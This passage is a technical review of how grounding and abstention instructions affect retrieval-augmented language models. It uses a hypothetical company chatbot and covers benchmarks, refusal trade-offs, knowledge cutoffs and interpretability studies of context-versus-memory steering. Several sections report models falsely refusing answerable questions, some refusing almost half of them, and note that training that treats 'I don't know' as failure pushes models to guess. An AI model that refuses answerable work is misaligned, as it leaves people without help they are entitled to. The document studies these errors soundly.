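If Tarn's search usually works, the most useful figure would be how much the strict wording lowers accuracy when the right page is in the prompt. Canedo warns against taking that figure from the first row of the table above (0.579 against 0.627), although the row seems to provide it.

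The strict prompt required a line beginning "Answer:", so the scoring program could always find the answer. The permissive prompt set no format, and the models usually replied in ordinary prose. When the program found no "Answer:" line, it used a backup method to extract an answer from the prose. This method recovered answers from 76 replies, all to the permissive prompt. The strict prompt appeared to do worse by 0.045 with the backup method on, but better by 0.039 when the same replies were scored without it. Both differences were larger than chance would readily explain, so testing more questions would not have resolved the contradiction.

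A fair test would ask for the same format under both prompts and check that the program parses the replies to each equally well. It would also vary the restriction to the documents separately from the demand for evidence, since Canedo found that just moving the evidence before the answer lowered F1 by 0.021. The RAG-Stress comparison avoided the format problem by changing a single clause, but its clauses tell the model which source to follow when sources conflict and don't restrict it to the documents.

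### Telling a model to abstain

Several published templates lack an explicit instruction to abstain when the passages do not contain the answer. Such an instruction worked poorly on small models in 2024. *A Tale of Trust and Accuracy* (Cuconasu, Trappolini and colleagues, 2024) compared *base* models, trained only to predict the next word, with *instruction-tuned* versions, trained further to follow requests. The largest had 8 billion weights. The prompt told the models to extract the answer from the documents and to reply "NO-RES" if no document contained it.

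When given one document that lacked the answer to a trivia question, the instruction-tuned Llama 2 replied "NO-RES" 30.23% of the time, while the base version rarely did. The base version was still more accurate (55.85% compared with 32.59%), and base models outscored their tuned counterparts in most of the tests.

Models could raise their accuracy score by disobeying the instruction. The single retrieved document contained a correct answer for only 39.15% of the trivia questions. Even if the base model got all of those right, it must have answered at least another 16.7% of the questions correctly without support from the document. A model that followed the instruction would have scored zero on those additional questions. Cuconasu and colleagues recognised this and described a trade-off between accuracy and trustworthiness.

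They also removed the "NO-RES" sentence. The tuned model's accuracy rose from 32.59% to 47.29%, while the base model's rose only from 55.85% to 58.09%. Some of the tuned model's extra correct answers presumably came from memory. Others may have been in the document, because the sentence also made the model refuse questions that the document answered. In a related test that also required a supporting quotation, one question was which Microsoft tool suits smaller migrations of files and settings. A document described Windows Easy Transfer as "recommended for general users", but the tuned version of Mistral 7B replied "NO-RES". The team doesn't report how often this happened.

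A year later, a larger model, GPT-4o, did better, though still not well. Foo and colleagues asked it 331 questions about Singapore government policies, from pensions to driving rules, after removing the entry that held each answer. They tested the opinion prompt, the strict prompt, which told the model to abstain when the answer was missing, and a basic prompt, which asked only for a citation, or the words "no citation" if no fact was relevant. The table, calculated from their rates, covers the tests in which the model received the five remaining entries most similar to the question. Answers count as acceptable if a grading model judged them fully or partly correct.

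| Prompt | Abstained | Acceptable answer | Mostly wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 40% | 18% | 42% |
| Opinion | 38% | 16% | 46% |
| Strict | 61% | 13% | 26% |

With the strict prompt, the model gave about 16 fewer bad answers per 100 questions than with the basic prompt, and about five fewer acceptable ones. That is a good tradeoff for a government chatbot, but the model still gave a mostly wrong answer to a quarter of the questions, even though the prompt explicitly allowed it not to answer.

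Under the strict prompt with five entries, GPT-4o abstained on 83.6% of the driving questions and 50.9% of the pension questions. The original pension entries often covered closely related situations. Foo and colleagues filtered them to remove duplicates, but an entry about a similar situation may still have looked like an answer.

Models also abstained less often when given more text. When GPT-4o received all the remaining entries instead of five, its abstention rate under the strict prompt fell to 49%. Cuconasu et al. likewise found that most of their models replied "NO-RES" less often as the number of documents grew. They suggest that extra documents distract the model, or that a long input weakens the instruction. A developer who adds pages to improve the chance of including the answer may therefore get more unsupported answers when no page contains it.

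The passages in Foo's test never contained the answer, so a model that always answered "I don't know" would have scored 100%. The test therefore can't measure how often a model wrongly refuses when the passages do contain the answer.

### Passages that contain part of the answer

If an employee asks about their notice period and the retrieved pages are about travel, the pages plainly don't contain the answer. The case is harder when a page gives the notice period for office staff but the employee works in the warehouse.

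*Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) defines a context as *sufficient* for a question if a plausible answer exists given the information in that context. The answer needn't be true, so Tarn's mistyped page is sufficient for the question about notice. A working system can use this test because applying it doesn't require knowing the correct answer. Gemini 1.5 Pro agreed with human labels on 93% of 115 difficult examples.

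The definition is strict. If the question is which country Ali lives in, "Ali lives in Paris" is insufficient, because Paris could be the one in Texas. Adding that Ali took a train from Paris to Marseille makes it sufficient. Most people would have answered "France" without the detail about the train. A prompt to answer "only from the context" doesn't specify how much doubt should lead to a refusal, and people could reasonably choose different thresholds.

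FaithEval, a widely used test set by Ming and colleagues, includes 2,400 unanswerable questions in which the context is relevant but omits the necessary detail. The expected reply is "unknown". *Thomson* (2026), a report on continual training of large models, describes an example in which the context gives 2009 figures for people who drive alone but only 2015 figures for carpooling, and the question asks which group was larger in 2009. Someone who knows how people commute might confidently say solo drivers, but the context doesn't establish it. *aiXamine* (2025), which uses FaithEval in a wider set of safety tests, counts a reply as correct if it identifies the question as unanswerable. According to *HalluLens* (2025), another benchmark of fabricated answers, models often gave confident wrong answers to such questions.

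Partial context can also help a model reach the right answer. On three public question sets, the models that Joren and colleagues tested answered 35% to 62% of questions correctly even though the context was insufficient. Some of these were yes-or-no questions that a guess would get right half the time. In others, the model combined the context with information from its own memory. For example, one question asks which role an actress from the film *Claudine's Return* played in the television series *Married... with Children*. The context lists the film's actresses but not their television roles, which the model has to recall from memory.

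Researchers disagree about whether that is a success. Joren and colleagues want a model to answer whenever the context and its memory together are enough. Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Faithfulness in LLMs*, want answers based strictly on the context and would count the same reply as an error. Each position suits some operators. The first is clearly better for a film quiz. At Tarn, an answer that combined part of a policy with the model's memory would be hard to check, and the citation beside it would support only the part from the policy.

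The chatbot's best reply to the warehouse worker is probably to state the rule for office staff and add that the page doesn't cover warehouse staff. This is neither an answer nor a refusal, so tests that sort every reply into those two groups give no credit for it.

### Measuring both errors on the same questions

Zhang and colleagues measured unsupported answers and false refusals together by giving each model the same question twice, once with a sufficient context and once with the key information removed or replaced. The prompt was strict and included an abstention clause: "If the contexts are insufficient to answer the question, do not guess." They tested 39 models with up to 70 billion weights on 3,344 questions. In the table, the first rate is for insufficient contexts and the second for sufficient ones, each averaged over four sets of questions. "Thinking" means the model writes out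 extended reasoning before it replies.

| Model | Unsupported answers | False refusals |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 32.6% | 7.7% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 23.0% | 7.5% |
| Qwen3.6-27B, thinking off | 27.9% | 6.4% |
| Qwen3.6-27B, thinking on | 56.6% | 2.1% |
| Qwen3.5-9B, thinking on | 17.3% | 8.6% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 12.2% | 48.4% |

Most of the 39 models gave unsupported answers far more often than false refusals. Olmo-3-7B had the lowest rate of unsupported answers, and a test like Foo's would have ranked it first. It did so by refusing almost half the questions it could have answered. Llama-2 showed the same pattern in the 2023 wording experiments.

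Thinking usually made models more likely to answer. In 10 of the 12 Qwen models that Zhang and colleagues tested with and without thinking, turning it on raised the rate of unsupported answers and lowered the rate of false refusals. They suggest that training which rewards correct answers and treats "I don't know" as a failure encourages models to attempt every question. Qwen3.5-9B was an exception. With thinking on, its rate of unsupported answers fell from 32.1% to 17.3%. It also answered correctly with the sufficient context and abstained with the insufficient one on 64.4% of questions, the best combined result in the study.

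Partial contexts were the hardest for most models. In one set, each question needs several facts, and the team removed one supporting passage. Gemma-4-31B answered 38.8% of these questions anyway, compared with 20.0% of single-fact questions whose passage no longer held the answer. The two sets contain different questions, so the gap may have other causes. The remaining passages can still contain the right name or date without the link that shows it is the answer, which makes a model more likely to guess and often to guess correctly.

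Some unsupported answers clearly involved memory. Zhang and colleagues counted how often models answered correctly when the context was insufficient. Every model sometimes did, and in most model families the larger models did so more often. The measure is approximate because it would also count lucky guesses.

A conflict between the passage and the model's memory also increased false refusals. For 791 questions, the team had both a true passage and a counterfactual one. Both contained an answer, so the prompt gave the models no reason to refuse. In 38 of the 39 models, false refusals were more common with the counterfactual passage. Llama-3.1-8B's rate rose from 3.8% to 18.5%, and Phi-4's from 8.5% to 24.3%. An employee who asked about Tarn's new leave policy might get "I don't know" because the policy conflicts with the model's memory.

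The study used one prompt, so it can't show whether different wording would have improved the balance. It also omits the leading commercial models. Joren and colleagues measured both errors in several 2024 commercial models, using their 115 labelled examples. With sufficient context, Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused 11.1% of questions and got 3.2% wrong, while Gemini 1.5 Pro refused 1.6% and got 14.3% wrong. With insufficient context, both models refused only about half the time. Each half of the set has about 60 questions, so a difference of a few points could easily be due to chance.

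### Abstention and coverage

*Coverage* is the share of questions that a system answers. An operator can make a system's answers more accurate by having it answer fewer questions, provided it withholds the doubtful answers first. How much coverage to give up depends on how often the search succeeds.

Let $s$ be the share of questions with a sufficient context, $u$ the rate of unsupported answers when the context is insufficient, and $r$ the rate of false refusals when it is sufficient. Out of all questions, a share $(1-s)u$ receive unsupported answers and a share $sr$ receive false refusals. The two are equal when

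$$s = \frac{u}{u+r}$$

For Gemma-4-31B, the two errors are equally common when the search succeeds 75% of the time. If Tarn's search succeeds more often than that, false refusals will be more common than unsupported answers, even though the model is three times as likely to answer when the passages lack the answer as it is to refuse when they contain it.

If the search succeeds for 900 of 1,000 questions and the rates from Zhang's test apply, Gemma-4-31B would give 23 unsupported answers and 67 false refusals, while Olmo-3-7B would give 12 and 435. Choosing Olmo would make sense only if an unsupported answer did about 34 times as much harm as a false refusal. That is conceivable for drug doses but seems unlikely at Tarn, where a refused employee can phone the personnel department. These rates come from contexts that the team built to be difficult, and pages on travel expenses would probably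 be easier for a model to reject.

Operators can control this balance only loosely through instructions, because nobody can predict how many refusals a firmer sentence will add. Joren and colleagues tried a more adjustable method. They combined a second model's judgment of whether the context was sufficient with the answering model's own estimate of how likely its answer was to be right. They used a simple statistical formula to predict from these two signals which answers were wrong, and the system withheld any answer whose predicted risk exceeded a threshold. They did not refuse every question with insufficient context, because models still answered many of those questions correctly. An operator can raise or lower the threshold and measure the effect on coverage.

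At the settings that withheld the most answers on HotpotQA, adding the sufficiency signal to the model's confidence raised accuracy by more than 10 percentage points among the answers Gemma 2 27B gave. The signal gave no gain for the same model on Musique, a harder set of multi-fact questions, of which the model answered only 18.4% correctly.

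## Multi-step questions, long answers and conversations

Most of the tests so far use questions that can be answered in a few words stated outright in a single passage. Employees also ask questions that need reasoning, request summaries of whole documents and follow up on earlier answers. When a question needs reasoning, it can be unclear what a grounding instruction allows.

### One fact from the page, one from memory

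Suppose Tarn moved its head office from Geneva to Milan after the model's training ended, and an employee asks which country the head office is in. The handbook page gives only the new city, not the country. To answer correctly, the model has to ignore its memory that the office is in Geneva but use its memory that Milan is in Italy.

Read literally, "use only the context" rules out the answer "Italy", and the model should reply that the documents don't name a country. Few people who write such a prompt want that reply. But if the prompt allows general geography, it has no rule for which other remembered facts the model may use. The model may also have memorised that the head office closes on 1 August, the Swiss national holiday, which was probably true only because the office was in Geneva. An instruction to follow the context when it conflicts with memory wouldn't help, because no page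 explicitly contradicts the closing date.

### Counterfactual reasoning in GPT-4o and GPT-5

In *Can LLMs Reconcile Knowledge Conflicts in Counterfactual Reasoning?*, Yamin, Ghosal and Wilder (2025) tested whether models can replace one remembered fact and keep using the others. They illustrate this by asking which country the Eiffel Tower would be in if Paris were in Italy. They tested commercial models with yes-or-no questions about cause and effect, where guessing would score 50%. Each prompt told the model to assume that one event causes another, then asked about a possible consequence.

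They asked GPT-4o directly, asked it to think step by step, and tested a version fine-tuned (trained further) on 160 examples with written reasoning. They also tested GPT-5 in its reasoning mode.

| Premise and memory | Example premise | Example question | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agree | Excessive rain causes flooding | Does it damage infrastructure? | 90% to 100% |
| Premise is new | Excessive rain makes Timmy eat vegetables | Does it improve Timmy's health? | 60% to 75%; about 90% after fine-tuning |
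| Conflict | Excessive rain expands deserts | Does it promote cactus growth? | Near 50%; slightly better after fine-tuning |
| Premise is irrelevant | Fatty food causes heart attacks | Does excessive rain lead to flooding? | High; GPT-5 nearly perfect |

The high scores in the first row are weak evidence that a model used the premise, because it could have answered correctly from memory alone. When the premise contradicted memory, accuracy fell to about the level of guessing, even with step-by-step prompting or GPT-5's reasoning mode.

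Some of the errors may be reasonable disagreements, though. A person could accept that rain expands deserts and still doubt that it helps cacti grow. The direct prompt, unlike the step-by-step one, also invited the model to "extrapolate beyond the given context". The experiment therefore measures how well models combine the two sources when they are free to do so, and a strict prompt could make the task harder.

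Yamin and colleagues also trained small models from scratch on an invented network of facts, then fine-tuned them on counterfactual questions. The models quickly learned to repeat whichever name appeared in the premise. They never did well on questions with irrelevant premises, although these made up a third of the fine-tuning examples. Evidently, it is easier to teach a model to follow the context than to recognize when the context matters. Including counterfactual questions in the original training brought accuracy close to 100%.

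### Combining passages and reasoning from them

To separate retrieved from memorised knowledge, Tan, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *PRGB Benchmark*, left a blank for the key value in each passage and asked the same question with three different values filled in. At Tarn, this would mean showing the model a leave page with 9 weeks, then 14, then 20. A model that relied on memory would give the same answer each time and could be right at most once. Qwen2.5 models got some values right and others wrong on roughly 30% of questions, so a test with one value per question would have overstated how reliably they read the passages.

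The benchmark tests three skills. Filtering means finding one fact among distracting passages, combination means collecting facts from several places, and reasoning means working out an answer that the passages don't state. These are scores out of 100 on the English questions:

| Model | Filtering | Combination | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 94.9 | 85.3 | 76.1 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 93.2 | 82.1 | 76.5 |
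| GPT-4o | 81.6 | 65.7 | 64.8 |
| Qwen3-32B, thinking on | 90.7 | 77.2 | 69.7 |
| Qwen3-32B, thinking off | 84.4 | 63.7 | 64.6 |

Every model in the table did best at filtering, the skill closest to the one-phrase tests. In a typical combination error, one passage described eucalyptus leaves as lanceolate (narrow and pointed) and another described them as oval, but GPT-4o reported only the first shape. The answer matched one passage but was incomplete, and no rule about outside knowledge would have corrected it.

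Thinking raised all three English scores for each of the four Qwen3 models that the team tested with and without it. This is compatible with the rise in unsupported answers that Zhang and colleagues found, because the passages here always support an answer, so attempting every question doesn't lower a model's score.

Some of the reasoning questions need outside knowledge, like the question about Milan. One is about the cost of borrowing books from Harvard, and the document supplied with it is about fees at Ivy League schools, so the fact that Harvard is one of them has to come from the model's memory. The benchmark counts this use of memory as correct. Tan and colleagues criticise other benchmarks for including an instruction to abstain, because models that follow instructions well then refuse more often. Tan and colleagues' own scores compare models and can't show the effect of adding a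 grounding instruction.

### Telling a model to ignore everything after a date

Researchers who test forecasting often want a model to predict events it has already read about. Some therefore tell it to ignore everything after a chosen date, an instruction they call a *prompted knowledge cutoff*. The model then has to suppress part of its memory and keep using the rest, although there are no retrieved passages.

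Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Can Prompts Rewind Time for LLMs?*, told models to answer "using only knowledge that was publicly available before" a given year. Averaged over three models, the instruction worked on about 82.5% of questions about facts that had changed and 70.0% of questions about words whose meanings had changed, but only 19.2% of questions about the consequences of a later event. With a cutoff in 2018, for example, a model asked for the year of the Tokyo Olympics should answer 2020, the scheduled year. The Games took place in 2021 because of the pandemic, which the question doesn't mention. Tarn's 1 August holiday is similar, since the model has to notice that a remembered fact depends on something it should no longer assume.

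Reasoning models did much better on these consequences. With the same prompt, DeepSeek-R1 succeeded on 72.3% and OpenAI's o3 on 47.8%, while DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o, which answer without extended reasoning, succeeded on 15.2% and 14.4%.

Asking an ordinary model to reason had a different effect. Asai, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Be Constrained to the Past?*, reused the same collection of questions and measured how often models chose the answer that fitted the cutoff:

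| Prompt | GPT-4o | Llama-3.3-70B | gpt-oss-120b |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cutoff instruction only | 50.5% | 39.0% | 61.6% |
| With "Let's think step by step" | 25.1% | 32.6% | 61.2% |
| With the cutoff restated first | 64.6% | 53.2% | 68.4% |
| With the cutoff restated, then relevant earlier facts | 66.4% | 58.6% | 70.2% |

They suspect that step-by-step reasoning makes a model bring up later events. Having the model write one short sentence restating the restriction helped all three models, and having it add a sentence of relevant facts and their dates helped slightly more. Developers could easily try this with a grounding instruction, but Asai and colleagues didn't test it with retrieved passages.

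The rates depend heavily on how each team ran the test. Under the same cutoff instruction, GPT-4o changed its usual answer on 56.7% of the consequence questions in the 2026 study, compared with 14.4% in the 2025 study. The 2026 study offered four answers instead of two and dropped questions that any of its models got wrong without a cutoff.

A model can use the forbidden fact in its reasoning and still give a correct final answer. In one reply from Asai and colleagues, the model writes that El Salvador's legislature voted to make Bitcoin legal tender in June 2021. It then gives its knowledge cutoff as 2020 and answers that the country hasn't adopted Bitcoin, which counts as a success.

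Remembered facts can also influence an answer without appearing in the reasoning. In *Simulated Ignorance Fails*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked nine models for the probability $p$ of various events and scored each forecast as $(p-y)^2$, where $y$ is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't, so lower scores are better. If a cutoff instruction worked, models would forecast events from before the end of their training no better than later ones. The instruction closed only 48% of the gap between the two groups. It closed 91% of the gap for business questions but 33% for politics and geopolitics, where the outcomes had probably received far more coverage.

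Li and colleagues compared two models on the same questions about late 2024 to test whether later events are harder to predict. DeepSeek-V3.2, which they treat as having seen the outcomes in training, scored 0.136 (lower is better), while GPT-5.1, whose training ended earlier, scored 0.204. On events that neither model had seen, GPT-5.1 did slightly better (0.21 compared with 0.23). Leaked knowledge is therefore a more likely explanation than difficulty.

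The three reasoning models had a larger remaining gap than the six others (0.086 compared with 0.064), although 98.8% of their written reasoning contained no reference to later events when the team asked for it. Reasoning models succeeded in the 2025 study, but the two teams measured different things. A model may work out that someone in 2018 would expect the Olympics in 2020, and choose that answer, while its probability estimates still benefit from what it remembers. Checking the written reasoning for later events would miss that influence.

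### Long answers

A long answer gives a model more opportunities to add something from memory. Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues (2025), in *The FACTS Leaderboard*, tested this with documents of up to 32,000 tokens and requests such as summaries and rewrites. Every prompt included a strict instruction such as "Answer the question using only the information provided in the context." The request writers avoided tasks that needed expert knowledge, mathematics or logical reasoning, so the test mostly separates length from the problems of multi-step questions.

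An answer passes only if every claim that needs support has it. If each claim independently had a 98% chance of being supported, a 20-claim answer would pass only $0.98^{20}$, or 67%, of the time. An answer also fails if it is too vague to be useful. For example, when a user asks for the main advantages and disadvantages of wind energy, a reply that it is clean but "has some challenges too" fails.

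| Model | Long grounded answers | Closed-book questions |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 74.2% | 63.2% |
| GPT-5 | 69.6% | 55.8% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 69.0% | 76.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 62.1% | 30.6% |
| GPT-5.1 | 50.0% | 43.2% |
| o3 | 36.2% | 57.1% |

GPT-5.2 led the grounding test in March 2026 with 76.17%, according to a newsletter by Mikhail Doroshenko. The newer Gemini 3 Pro answered far more questions from memory than Gemini 2.5 Pro but did worse at keeping to a document.

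Two models, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5, grade the answers, and the score is the average of their verdicts. In a set of 320 answers that people also rated, Gemini accepted only 83.3% of the answers people considered grounded, and GPT-5 only 72.6%. At those rates, a model whose answers were all grounded would score about 78%, so the leading models may be closer to perfect than their scores suggest. Gemini also accepted about half of the ungrounded answers, and GPT-5 about a third. Because every prompt was strict, the test can't measure how much the instruction helped.

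### Conversations

In a conversation, the prompt also contains the earlier questions and answers. *MTRAG* (Katsis, Rosenthal and colleagues, 2025) counts an answer as faithful if it agrees with either the passages or the earlier conversation. This is sensible when the earlier answers are right. But if Tarn's chatbot wrongly tells an employee that parental leave lasts 12 weeks, and three questions later the employee asks for a return date, a date based on 12 weeks would count as faithful even though it contradicts the handbook.

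A team at IBM built 110 conversations, averaging 7.7 turns, about Wikipedia pages, personal finance, government websites and technical documentation. Almost all of the nine models tested scored lower on later questions than on first ones, even when they received the right passages. The score compares each answer with a reference answer and the passages, so the drop could mean that later answers left out information, were less faithful to the passages, or both. In a smaller comparison, people rated the faithfulness of GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B at 3.5 out of 4, and the human-corrected reference answers at 3.8.

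Searching also becomes harder as a conversation continues. The best search program's top five results included 89% of the relevant passages for first questions, but 47% for later ones. Follow-up questions are often fragments, such as "its address?" after a question about Apple's chief executive. Katsis and colleagues had a model rewrite these as complete questions, which improved the search, but the 47% already includes that improvement. A model given a strict prompt that works well on first questions will therefore receive insufficient passages more often later in the conversation. The models also scored much lower on questions that the passages didn't answer.

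These results probably understate the difficulty of a real conversation, because people corrected the chatbot's earlier answers before the test, so a model never had to recover from its own mistake. The models also received their instructions with every question, so the experiment can't show whether a rule stated once at the start loses its effect. *RaguTeam at SemEval-2026 Task 8* (2026) describes a competition based on MTRAG that requires replies "grounded strictly in the provided documents", but it also supplies the earlier conversation, and models write only the final reply.

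## What the instruction changes inside the model

Researchers can study a model with public weights by recording the numbers it computes while answering, altering some of them and checking whether the answer changes. Minder and colleagues did this with two opposite instructions, one to answer from the context and one to answer from memory. In a small Llama model, they found one adjustable quantity that largely determined which source the model used.

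A language model processes its prompt in a series of *layers*. Llama-3.1-8B has 32. For every token, the model keeps a state, which is a list of several thousand numbers, and each layer adds to it. Part of the addition comes from *attention*, which uses many parallel units called *heads* to bring in information from earlier tokens. The rest comes from a *feed-forward block*, which handles one token at a time and holds most memorised facts. The model predicts the next word from the last token's state after the final layer.

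### One false statement, two opposite instructions

In Minder's task, the model is given a context in which the capital of France is London, and is asked for the capital of France. The right answer is Paris if the instruction is "Ignore the context" and London if it is "Only listen to the context". The rest of the prompt stays the same, so any difference inside the model must come from the instruction.

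The first instruction tells the model to disregard the documents, which goes further than a permissive prompt. The second resembles an ordinary strict prompt.

An item counts as correct only if the model gets both versions right. For $N$ items,

$$\text{pair accuracy} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} C_i M_i$$

where $C_i$ is 1 if the model gives the context's answer when told to listen, and $M_i$ is 1 if it gives the memorised answer when told to ignore the context. Otherwise each is 0. A model that always followed the same source would score 0, and one that picked between the two answers at random would score 25%.

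Most of the items came from a dataset that pairs Wikipedia facts with paragraphs a language model wrote to support false answers. Minder and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the version trained to follow requests, on 2,048 examples, raising its pair accuracy to about 90%. Putting ten solved examples in the prompt worked nearly as well (88%). They also replaced the instruction sentence with a number, "Context weight: 0" or "Context weight: 1". A model fine-tuned on the numbers could also follow the sentences, but one fine-tuned on the sentences did poorly with the numbers.

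### Swapping internal states between prompts

To find where the instruction takes effect, the team used *activation patching*. They ran the model on the "ignore" prompt and stored some of the model's internal numbers. Then they ran it on the "listen" prompt and replaced the corresponding numbers with the stored ones. If the model now answers "Paris" even though the prompt tells it to listen to the context, the stored numbers must affect whether it relies on the context or on its memory.

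They overwrote only what attention added to the last token's state, because attention carries information from the instruction to that token. In the fine-tuned Llama, replacing these additions in layers 12 to 16 was enough to switch the answer from London to Paris, and the reverse swap switched it back.

Those layers might have encoded the answer itself or only the choice of source. To find out which, Minder and colleagues estimated the probability of each answer at each layer. When they turned an "ignore" prompt into a "listen" prompt, the probability of "London" stayed low until after layer 24, well past the layers they had changed. The middle layers therefore seem to encode the choice of source, and later layers seem to add the answer from that source.

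Two more swaps supported this account. In one, both prompts had the "ignore" instruction but were about different countries, so the memorised answers were Paris and Rome. In the other, both had the "listen" instruction but different cities in their contexts. The memorised answer and the context's answer entered at partly different layers, and neither swap worked well without layer 24. Minder and colleagues suggest that this layer brings in one answer or the other depending on the instruction.

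The feed-forward blocks store the facts, but overwriting all their additions at the last token raised the probability of the other memorised answer to at most 54%, compared with 86% for overwriting the attention additions of just seven layers. This fits earlier evidence that a model looks up a fact while processing the earlier words, such as "France", and that attention then carries the result to the last token.

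### One direction at layer 16

A list of several thousand numbers can be treated as a point in a space with that many dimensions. At layer 16, the last layer that carried the choice, Minder and colleagues looked for a single direction in this space along which the two instructions differ. They kept the model's weights fixed and adjusted the direction until swapping only the component along it between two paired prompts made the model give the other prompt's answer.

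Once they had the direction, they could remove the instruction from the prompt and set the value themselves:

$$\tilde{h} = (I - uu^\top)\,h + c\,u$$

Here $h$ is the last token's state after layer 16, $u$ is the direction (a vector of length 1), $I$ is the identity matrix, which leaves a state unchanged, and $c$ is the chosen value. The first term is the original state without its component along $u$, and the second adds a new one with value $c$. The team used $c = 6$ for context and $c = -6$ for memory. If a state had a value of 4 along the direction, steering it towards memory would replace the 4 with −6 and leave the rest of the state at that layer unchanged.

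With no instruction in the prompt, this steering gave the fine-tuned model a pair accuracy of 83%. The same model scored 95% with a written instruction, though the paper reports a score closer to 90% in a separate test. Steering the ordinary instruct model, which had not been trained on the task, gave 73%, well above its score with the written instruction. That model could evidently follow either source, but the written instruction often failed to make it follow the intended one.

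The team measured how far apart the two written instructions placed the value along the direction in several versions of the model. Versions with a larger separation also had higher pair accuracy, with a correlation of 0.908. A correlation among a few related models is modest evidence by itself, but together with the steering results it suggests that an instruction is weak when it moves this value too little.

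Fine-tuning is unlikely to be the only source of the direction. The team found it in a fine-tuned model, but it also worked in the ordinary instruct model and, when the prompt included ten solved examples, in the base model. Without examples, the steered base model scored 0%. Minder and colleagues found comparable directions in Gemma-2 9B and Mistral-v0.3 7B.

All three models are small by current standards, and the prompts asked for one-word answers. Both fine-tuning and steering worked better when the model could copy the answer from the context. In the arithmetic questions, for example, the models did worse when the context gave only an intermediate step, such as 5+1 = 8, than when it gave the final answer, such as (5+1)/2 = 7. Fine-tuned Llama also lost a little accuracy on questions that linked two facts and much more on arithmetic. A Tarn employee who asks for a return date needs the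 handbook's 16 weeks and a calculation, so we can conclude little from these results about whether steering would help.

The written passages also have a flaw. The paper includes one that supports the claim that a man is a citizen of Tunisia but calls him "Finnish-born". A model that answered "Finland" could have taken that answer from the passage rather than from memory.

### Attention heads as an earlier explanation

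Earlier studies looked for individual attention heads that determine whether a model relies on the prompt or on its own memory. Their prompts contained a false statement but usually no instruction about whether to believe it, so they were studying which source the model uses by default.

Yu, Merullo and Pavlick (2023), in *Characterizing Mechanisms for Factual Recall in Language Models*, told models that the capital of Poland was London and then asked for the capital. They measured how strongly each of the 384 attention heads in Pythia-1.4b, a small open model, pushed the answer towards "Warsaw" or "London". One head in layer 15 consistently pushed the answer towards the memorised city. Multiplying that head's output by −0.7 raised the share of answers that followed the context from 26% to 86.2% and reduced the share of memorised answers from 43% to 4%, across nearly 63,000 combinations of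 country and false capital.

Pushing the model towards its memorised answers was much harder, and strengthening the same head raised their share only to 50%. The head also promoted geographical words in general, and on a broader set of facts the same adjustment produced more invalid answers and fewer answers from either source. The control Yu and colleagues found for capital cities would not help with questions about parental leave.

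A head can also favour memory by making the answer in the prompt less probable. In *Competition of Mechanisms*, Ortu, Jin and colleagues (2024) gave models prompts such as "Redefine: iPhone was developed by Google. iPhone was developed by". GPT-2, a model from 2019, favoured the false answer in 96% of 10,000 cases. The most active heads all drew on the position of the planted word, "Google", including the heads that favoured the true answer. The heads that favoured the true answer worked mainly by making "Google" less probable, not by making "Apple" more probable.

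*Cutting Off the Head Ends the Conflict* (2024) divided the heads of a larger GPT-2 into memory heads and context heads, and showed that disabling some of them could control the answer. In one experiment, the prompt contained one statement that agreed with the model's memory and one that contradicted it. The model gave the remembered answer 97.6% of the time, but it copied that answer from the agreeing statement instead of retrieving it from memory. If Tarn's search returned both the old handbook and the new one, an answer of "12 weeks" could therefore come from the context, and an instruction to use only the context would not rule it out.

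The division between heads seems less clear in newer models. Dotsinski, Thakur and colleagues (2025), in *On the Generalizability of "Competition of Mechanisms"*, reproduced Ortu's main results on the original models but found far less specialisation among the heads of Llama 3.1 8B, the model in which Minder's team identified its direction. *Taming Knowledge Conflicts in Language Models* (2025) reports that the two kinds of knowledge overlap within heads. In their summary of that study, Fouilhé and colleagues add that heads can switch roles when the conflict changes slightly, so adjusting a single head may not work reliably.

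The explanations based on attention heads and on directions can both be true. Many heads can add to the model's running state along the same direction, and which heads do so could vary between prompts. That would explain why a direction might carry over to new questions better than a head does, though none of these studies tested this directly.

### How far a single direction carries over

Later studies found similar controls using other methods. *REAL* (2025) searched Llama3-8B for the layers most useful for steering between context and memory, and chose layers 5, 11, 12 and 13 to 16, which overlap heavily with Minder's range. *That's Deprecated!* (2025) steered models that write code, and its results suggest that steering a model towards memory works best for material that appeared often in its training data.

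The most extensive test, *Which Knowledge Should LLMs Trust?* (Lou, Hu and colleagues, October 2026), used no instructions. The researchers averaged a model's internal states on questions alone and on the same questions preceded by a false passage, then took the difference between the two averages as the direction. Adding it made the model rely more on its memory, and subtracting it made the model rely more on the context.

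They worked out the direction and its strength on NQ-Swap, a set of Wikipedia passages with swapped names, and then applied both unchanged to other sets. These are the shares of answers from the intended source for Llama-3.1-8B, before and after steering:

| Test set | Steered towards memory | Steered towards context |
|---|---|---|
| ParaConflict | 15.8% → 83.9% | 81.4% → 90.8% |
| MacNoise | 46.2% → 60.0% | 27.0% → 34.1% |
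| MemoTrap | 66.7% → 75.4% | 30.0% → 53.3% |
| CounterFact | 35.7% → 38.9% | 60.0% → 60.7% |

Every figure changed as intended, but the changes ranged from less than one point to 68 points. The direction barely affects results on CounterFact, a standard set of simple factual statements, so it isn't a general switch between retrieved text and memory.

Lou and colleagues also tested Minder's method. On NQ-Swap, it raised Llama's accuracy from 33.7% to 53.5% on answers from memory and from 49.4% to 52.3% on answers from the context. Pair accuracy requires the model to succeed at both, so it could not have exceeded 52.3%, whereas Minder's team reported 73% for the same instruct model on their own data. Part of the gap may come from scoring, since Lou and colleagues gave no credit for replies that mentioned both answers.

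The effect of steering towards the context depended on the kind of retrieved document. Steering raised Llama's score from 62.0% to 82.0% on a test with deliberately false documents, but only from 23.7% to 25.8% on one with ordinary search results, which can be long, outdated or only partly relevant. None of the four models gained more than 2.5 points on this second test. Most wrong answers there probably have causes other than a preference for memory, such as a page that lacks the answer.

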